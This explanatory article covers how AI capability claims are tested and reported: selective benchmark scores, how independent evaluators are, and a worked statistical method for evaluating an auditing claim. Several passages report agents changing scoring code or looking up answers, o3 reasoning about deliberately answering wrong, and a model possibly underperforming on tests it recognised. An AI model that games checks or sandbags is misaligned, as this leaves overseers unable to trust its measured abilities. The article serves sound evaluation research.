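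OpenAI made itself harder to believe by giving Forlini three different explanations for the page's disappearance. It first blamed a bug in its publishing software, then an internet outage, and finally said it couldn't disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the scores.

Reuel and Hardy's concern also applies to scores that never changed. OpenAI notes under its table that each score is the highest at any level of reasoning effort. Suppose a model's true score is 60% at all six levels, and chance typically moves each result by two points. The best of the six results will average about 62.5%. An equally good rival with only one published result will average 60% and seem to be behind. This effect doesn't matter when the gap is 40 points, as on Terminal-Bench Science, but it could easily produce the 0.3-point gap on DeepSWE.

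Their second complaint, which is harder to answer, was that the system card, the technical document OpenAI publishes with a model, gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test and didn't say how many questions it had. The difference between 4.2% and 2% is about one answer if the test had 50 questions, but 110 answers if it had 5,000, and someone should be able to explain a difference that large.

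### Tests that people had proposed for AGI

Since Brockman and Huang hadn't named a test, the AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed. The society ran none of the tests itself. It concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and that many of the proposed tests had never been tried on Astra.

The oldest test is Turing's imitation game, now called the Turing test. The AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for it and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers can't explain. The Lovelace Test is an odd one for language models, because their designers can't fully explain most of their output, good or bad.

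Another test on the list, the coffee test credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra can't attempt that without a robot, and people disagree about whether it should have to. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures how many paid human jobs a machine could do. It is very close to the definition in OpenAI's charter, and running it properly would mean putting Astra to work in a large sample of jobs and having employers judge the results. None of the scores in OpenAI's announcement come from a test like this.

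Marcus answered Huang with a newer test that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had devised for a bet about the state of AI at the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of its ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following a new film well enough to explain the characters' motives, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layman's description, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

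Three of the ten are far harder: a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Passing requires eight, so a system that managed the other seven would still need at least one achievement that hardly any human ever reaches. Chen and colleagues called this kind of requirement unfair in *Nature*. The test may be better suited to judging whether a system surpasses people than whether it matches them.

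Astra has relevant results on a few of the tasks. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, but those are small grid puzzles, and commercial games are much richer. It also formalised OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes proof, but the task requires doing this for arbitrary proofs. Marcus would lose his bet if Astra passed the test, but he and Brundage wrote down the tasks and the threshold long before the model existed.

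### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Its headline comparison this time was with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) found that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had dropped nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable. It also found that OpenAI had run Astra at its second-highest effort setting and compared it with Fable at its highest.

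The missing tasks have a limited effect. If Fable averaged 60% on its 113 tasks, its average over all 122 would be between 56% and 63%, depending on the other nine, which is still below Astra's 65.5%. The effort settings are a bigger problem for the claim about cost, since the highest setting can cost far more for a small gain. thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, but that the leading models are all tied at 62 at the next setting down.

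Other outside results were also mixed. The new Astra was level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. It scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, about double the previous record, so the objection that these models have no bodies may soon be irrelevant. Astra also did best on a test of taste in designing experiments, although thezvi suspects that some of the answers had leaked.

The specialists who tested the model for dangerous abilities disagreed more sharply. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, reviews their findings from OpenAI's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On biology, OpenAI's own tests showed little change since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions. On computer security, the UK's AI Security Institute placed the model among the very best, but the security firm Irregular found no improvement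 over GPT-6 Astra.

The two findings on computer security don't conflict, because GPT-6 Astra was already among the best. The ones on biology are harder to reconcile. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and performed below its ability on them, deliberately or not. OpenAI did report more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when someone was testing it. But if he is right, there must be a reason the model did this on SecureBio's tests and not on Sequitur's. It is at least as likely that the two groups asked about different things, as Artificial Analysis did in its two tests of office work. Comparing their questions would be a good start, and running both sets on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with the same graders would be better.

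### How independent were the evaluators?

An evaluator described as independent may still depend on the company for access to the model, money, or permission to publish, and the company may be able to see the test in advance.

| Evaluator | Access to the model | Tie to OpenAI | Could OpenAI see the test? | What the evaluator published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, testing o3 | Tested the released version, months after the announcement | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath | Yes, most of it | At first kept the funding quiet, then published a much lower score than OpenAI's |
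| ARC Prize, testing GPT-6 Astra | Had results on the day of release | Its president praised the model in OpenAI's announcement | The scored games pass through OpenAI's servers | Both scores, with a statement that it wasn't claiming AGI |
| Artificial Analysis, testing GPT-6 Astra | Can buy access to released models like any customer | Compares models that OpenAI sells | Public questions only, in principle | A score level with the older model's |
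| Specialists testing GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested the model for OpenAI's safety assessment | OpenAI gave them access | Varies | Findings that appear in OpenAI's own system card |

ARC Prize handled this rather well, despite having every reason to enjoy the attention. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model it had ever tested, and OpenAI printed the quotation near the top of its announcement. But on the same day ARC Prize published the score of 62.7% and declined to call the model AGI. OpenAI quoted only the praise, as an evaluator should expect when it lets a company quote it, so someone who read only the announcement would have missed the disclaimer.

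Epoch AI is a more complicated case. It accepted OpenAI's money but still published an unflattering score for o3, and someone has to pay mathematicians to write hard problems. Keeping the funding secret was worse than accepting it, because readers who know that a company paid for a test can take that into account.

In version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, tests with private questions carry 60% of the weight. This makes the index harder to game than a public benchmark, but customers have to trust that the firm wrote good questions and marked the answers correctly.

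Artificial Analysis can test a released model without OpenAI's cooperation, which is a big advantage. But it has access only to the finished model, so it can't find out how many times OpenAI ran a benchmark before reporting a score, or whether the training data contained the questions.

Evaluators working inside the company could find out both. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By early December OpenAI had announced that it would allow what Mowshowitz called "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

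How much the public learns from embedded evaluators will depend on the terms they work under. They could count the failed runs, search the training data for test questions, and confirm that the model on sale is the one that was tested. Those checks would have quickly settled most of the arguments about o3. But if the evaluators need OpenAI's permission to publish, they may be able to tell customers less than Artificial Analysis can, even if they know far more.

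## How an evaluator can test a claim and word the verdict

Evaluators inside an AI company can see more than outsiders, but both have to decide what would count as evidence before they look at any results. Suppose a company says its model "can audit company accounts" and publishes three reports in which the model found expensive errors that human auditors had missed.

An accounting firm can't tell from three reports how often the model misses an error. Even if the company had drawn the three cases at random and reported every attempt, three successes out of three would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. If the company picked the best three from a larger number, the firm can't infer any useful lower limit on the rate from them.

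### From a claim to a test

"Audit" covers too many tasks for one test, including questioning managers, counting stock in warehouses and signing a legal opinion. The evaluator might narrow the claim to finding every material misstatement when given a company's ledger, invoices, bank statements and draft accounts. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to affect someone who relies on the accounts.

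*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of narrowing in a checklist based on a review of benchmarks. Under the checklist, developers define the ability, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the ability's parts separately. If the model misses an error because it misread a scanned invoice, a separate test of reading scans will reveal that.

The evaluator also has to decide which companies the claim is about, for example those in one country with 50 to 250 employees, excluding banks and insurers. The test cases should come from a random sample of these companies. More than a quarter of the benchmarks in the review relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators, where the examiners chose easy numbers. Success on its questions doesn't predict success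 with larger numbers. Exercises from an auditing textbook would have a similar fault if each contained a single error and tidy figures.

The evaluator then defines success. For example, the model might succeed on a set of accounts if its report identifies every misstatement larger than 5% of the year's profit and raises no more than one false alarm. Without the limit on false alarms, it could succeed by flagging every entry. Some sets of accounts should contain no misstatements, and the evaluator should report the results for those separately, because if only one set in ten contains a misstatement, a program that always answers "no errors" will be right 90% of the time.

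The cases also have to be new to the model. Published accounts may be in its training data, along with news stories about any fraud in them. The evaluator could instead get private records with the companies' permission, change the names, and pay experienced auditors to plant errors. A second auditor should check that each error can be found from the files.

The evaluator should write down all of these decisions before getting access to the model, because a written pass criterion is harder to change afterwards. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also recommends drafting the report of the results in advance.

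### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the model passes on all 20 sets of accounts. A model with a true success rate of p would do this with probability p²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 86%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate is at least 86%. By the same calculation, a model that fails all 20 could still have a true rate of up to 14%.

| Independent cases | If all succeed, the true rate is at least | If none succeed, the true rate is at most |
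|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

These are one-sided limits, which suit the question of whether the rate is at least a certain value. The usual two-sided 95% interval for 20 successes out of 20 starts at 83%. A few failures lower the one-sided limit a lot, to 72% for 18 successes out of 20.

The limits apply only to the kinds of company sampled and the set-up tested. Twenty failures by a model that couldn't open spreadsheets put no limit on what it could do with a tool that opens them.

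They also assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the evaluator has only 20 companies but makes 100 cases by writing five versions of each company's accounts. If the model misunderstands how a company values its stock, it will probably fail all five versions, so the five results together tell us little more than one would. A standard formula for the number of independent cases that n related ones are worth is

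effective number = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of versions per company and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same company. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 cases are worth about 33. If ρ is 1, they are worth 20.

If the model passes all 100, the results don't vary, so the evaluator can't estimate ρ from them. The safe course is to count companies and give the model a pass for a company only if it passes all five versions. The lower limit is then 86%, compared with 97% for 100 independent cases. Running the model several times on the same accounts is necessary to estimate pass^k, the chance that every attempt succeeds, but it can't replace testing more companies.

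When results vary, it can help to use a statistical analysis that estimates each test item's difficulty along with the models' accuracy. NIST, the US standards agency, demonstrated this in its report AI 800-3, using 22 models and three benchmarks.

### Running the test

The evaluator should test at least two set-ups: the product as customers will use it, and the best system the evaluator can build around the model. The items used to tune the second system should be kept separate from those used for the final score. The International Network suggests starting with two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though it adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages.

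With 100 sets of accounts, that split would leave 20 to 30 for measuring the result, and even a perfect score on 30 would show only that the rate is at least 90%. When cases are this expensive to make, it seems better to tune on 20 and keep 80 for the test. Suppose 60 of those 80 contain misstatements and 20 are clean. The evaluator runs each set-up three times on every case, then again on a version with the suppliers renamed and the ledger in a different order.

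Fewer than a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with people. For this test, qualified auditors should get the same files, definition of a misstatement and ban on phoning the company as the model. If the model can run code, the auditors should be allowed to use spreadsheets. The person marking the reports shouldn't know which ones the model wrote.

Suppose that, on the first run, the model passes on 48 of the 60 accounts with misstatements, while the auditors pass on 42. The model's rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 89%. Since both worked on the same accounts, we can compare them by looking at the accounts where only one passed. Say there were 12 of these, and the model passed on nine and the auditors on three. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 15% of the time, so the test doesn't show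 that the model is better than auditors, even at the paperwork.

The report should list every attempt, including runs that crashed and prompts the evaluators gave up on. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute describes asking its researchers to report negative results as well as positive ones, partly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

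### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the record of what the model read, did and wrote during a run. It can show that a pass was undeserved. For example, the model might have found a forgotten file listing the planted errors, or noticed that the entries the auditors had altered were the only ones saved in March.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases in which agents looked up the answers online or changed the scoring code to report success. They also describe a bug in one scoring program that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. When they read transcripts from the airline tasks in τ-bench, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused leading agents' pass^5 scores to understate their ability by nearly half.

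A transcript can also show that a passing answer would be useless to a customer. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Similarly, an audit report might name every error but explain them too poorly for anyone to act on it.

Evaluators often can't read every transcript, so *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests starting with successes that took suspiciously few steps and runs by a model that solved hard tasks while failing easy ones. NIST had too many transcripts to read when it searched its past tests for cheating, so it gave language models a list of known tricks and had them score each transcript. The International Network advises evaluators to check a sample of such scores against human judgments, since the reviewing model makes mistakes.

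### Why "cannot" is harder to prove than "can"

One verified success refutes the claim that a model cannot find a hidden loan in a set of accounts. A success is verified if an auditor has confirmed that the loan is there and the transcript shows no leaked answer or human help. No number of failures can prove as firmly that the model cannot do this, because another prompt or tool might work.

Even within one set-up, a run of failures doesn't show that the model will keep failing. A model that fails all 20 trials could still have a 14% chance of success per attempt, and at that rate someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 78% of the time.

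Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar problem in sociology. In 2017, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades for teenagers in a large American study, and all of them did badly. Their failure would show that nobody can predict how young people's lives will turn out only if the methods were varied enough, the sample was large enough, and the data included the facts that matter. Later interviews with 40 of the families showed that some of those facts were missing. For example, one child had done better than predicted thanks to a strong network of people outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded. The failures supported the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor.

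An evaluator who claims that a model lacks an ability needs the same kind of argument. The evaluator has to show that the set-ups were varied, the budget was large enough, and the model had the tools it needed and was trying to do well. Kirgis and colleagues quote reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 decided to answer physics questions wrongly to avoid an expected penalty for doing too well.

METR (2024) asks evaluators to read every run that did not get full marks and explain why. They should also state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to improve it. If that team succeeds quickly, the first team was too early in concluding that the model lacks the capability.

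The asymmetry largely disappears when the claim is about one stated set-up. If the company says its product, as sold, reliably finds material misstatements, 20 failures in 20 attempts refute that claim, even if a better prompt might have worked.

### What a mistake would cost

A model that is good at finding false entries may also be good at hiding them. Suppose a safety evaluator wants to know whether the model could falsify accounts well enough to fool auditors. The evaluator thinks that releasing a model with this ability without precautions would cause $50 million of harm, and that unnecessary precautions would cost $1 million. Precautions are worth their cost if the probability that the model has the ability is above 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%.

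An accounting firm considering the model as an auditor is in the opposite position. Suppose the firm would gain $100,000 by buying the model if it is good enough and lose $400,000 if it isn't. The firm should buy only if the probability that the model is good enough is above 400/(400 + 100), or 80%. If both probabilities are 50%, the safety evaluator should treat the model as capable of falsifying accounts, and the firm should not treat it as capable of auditing them. These decisions are consistent because the evaluator and the firm face different losses.

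A safety evaluator needs strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, while a buyer needs strong evidence that it has one. METR's example protocol for dangerous capabilities puts the burden of proof on showing inability. If evaluators need to be 95% confident that a model is below a danger threshold and their confidence interval still includes the threshold, they must either run more trials or treat the model as above it. They also have to correct for stopping early, because someone who checks after every round and stops at the first reassuring result will be wrongly reassured more than 5% of the time.

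The consequences of a wrong verdict also affect how to count runs that are hard to classify. If a model refuses to falsify accounts on ethical grounds, METR's guidelines class that as a spurious failure, so a safety evaluator shouldn't count it as a lack of ability. If the model refuses to open a payroll file during an audit, a buyer should count a failure, because customers will get the same refusal. METR also warns evaluators against choosing which runs to exclude in a way that lowers the score. A buyer should instead guard against exclusions that raise the score, because the seller would like it to be higher.

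The evaluator should still report the same 48 passes out of 60 to everyone, without adjusting the result for either party's caution. Each reader can then apply their own threshold.

### Where the guidance disagrees, and what it costs

Published guidance agrees on many points, such as setting clear objectives, estimating uncertainty and reading some transcripts. It agrees less on how much help to give a model. METR wants to measure the performance that someone could reach with a plausible amount of extra work. The International Network treats this as one possible goal and measuring performance in realistic use as another. It wants every model scored the same way, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance.

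Evaluators also disagree about disclosure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. But UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an account of the Network's 2025 discussions, lists both what to share and how flexible a report template should be as open questions.

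Buyers can use standard benchmarks, their own tests, or both. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on how to choose, run and report benchmarks. In August, NIST published a draft four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An accounting firm could use a standard benchmark to reject weak models cheaply, then test the rest on its own kind of accounts, which is a better guide to which one to buy.

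Following all this advice is expensive. METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. In the audit example, if an auditor costs $800 a day and needs one day to prepare each set of accounts, preparing 100 sets would cost $80,000. If an audit takes a person three days, having auditors work through the final 80 sets would cost another $192,000.

Computing could cost even more. METR recommends a computing budget of at least twice the cost of the human labour for each task, which here means $4,800 per run. Three runs of one set-up on 80 accounts could therefore cost up to $1.15 million. A safety evaluator may need to spend that much because a criminal might. A firm that would never pay more than $200 for the model's part of an audit should cap each run at $200 and state the cap next to the score. The 240 runs would then cost at most $48,000.

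The International Network leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. A sensible minimum for a buyer is to fix the success rule in advance, test the model on at least 20 new, unrelated cases, count every attempt, and read all the failures and the quickest successes. Dropping the human comparison saves the most money, and the only drawback is that the evaluator can't then say how the model compares with people.

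### Wording the verdict

The Network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so evaluators who follow it still have to decide what they can claim. A good verdict includes the task, the set-up and the evidence, which "can" or "cannot" alone would leave out.

A ranking of models may hold in more settings than their success rates do. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a test of image recognition, with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. An evaluator might therefore expect the better of two auditing models to stay ahead at other firms, without promising that either will keep its score.

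| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "On this occasion, the model found every material misstatement in one company's accounts." | An auditor's check of the report, and a transcript showing no leaked answers or undisclosed help |
| "With these tools, this budget and up to ten attempts, the model can find misstatements that auditors missed." | Successes on new cases, a count of all attempts, and a second team that gets similar results with the same set-up |
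| "As sold, the product found every material misstatement in 48 of 60 new sets of accounts (95% interval: 68% to 89%)." | A random sample of companies, a success rule fixed in advance, and results for every case |
| "At 95% confidence, the product finds every material misstatement in at least 95% of accounts of this kind." | For example, 59 passes out of 59 unrelated cases, with false alarms on clean accounts reported separately |
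| "The model is good at finding misstatements in company accounts generally." | High success rates across industries, company sizes and accounting rules, including altered and unfamiliar cases, with no large group where it usually fails |
| "The test found no clear difference between the model and qualified auditors." | The same cases and conditions for both, blind marking, and an interval showing how large a difference the test could have missed |
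| "The model did not succeed in any of 20 trials with the set-ups described, so its success rate there is probably below 14%." | A list of the set-ups and budgets, and a reading of the failed runs to rule out faults in the test |
| "A well-funded user is unlikely to get this ability from the model." | Hundreds of failures in strong set-ups, further training that didn't help, no sign of deliberate failure, and a second team that couldn't do better |
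| "The test does not settle whether the model has this ability." | An interval that includes both acceptable and unacceptable rates, or faults in the test that the evaluators couldn't fix |

If the company released the transcripts and an outside auditor checked them, its three reports could justify the first of these verdicts, once for each set of accounts. To advertise that its model "can audit company accounts", the company would need evidence for the fifth verdict and another test, covering the questioning, stock-counting and judgment that this one left out.
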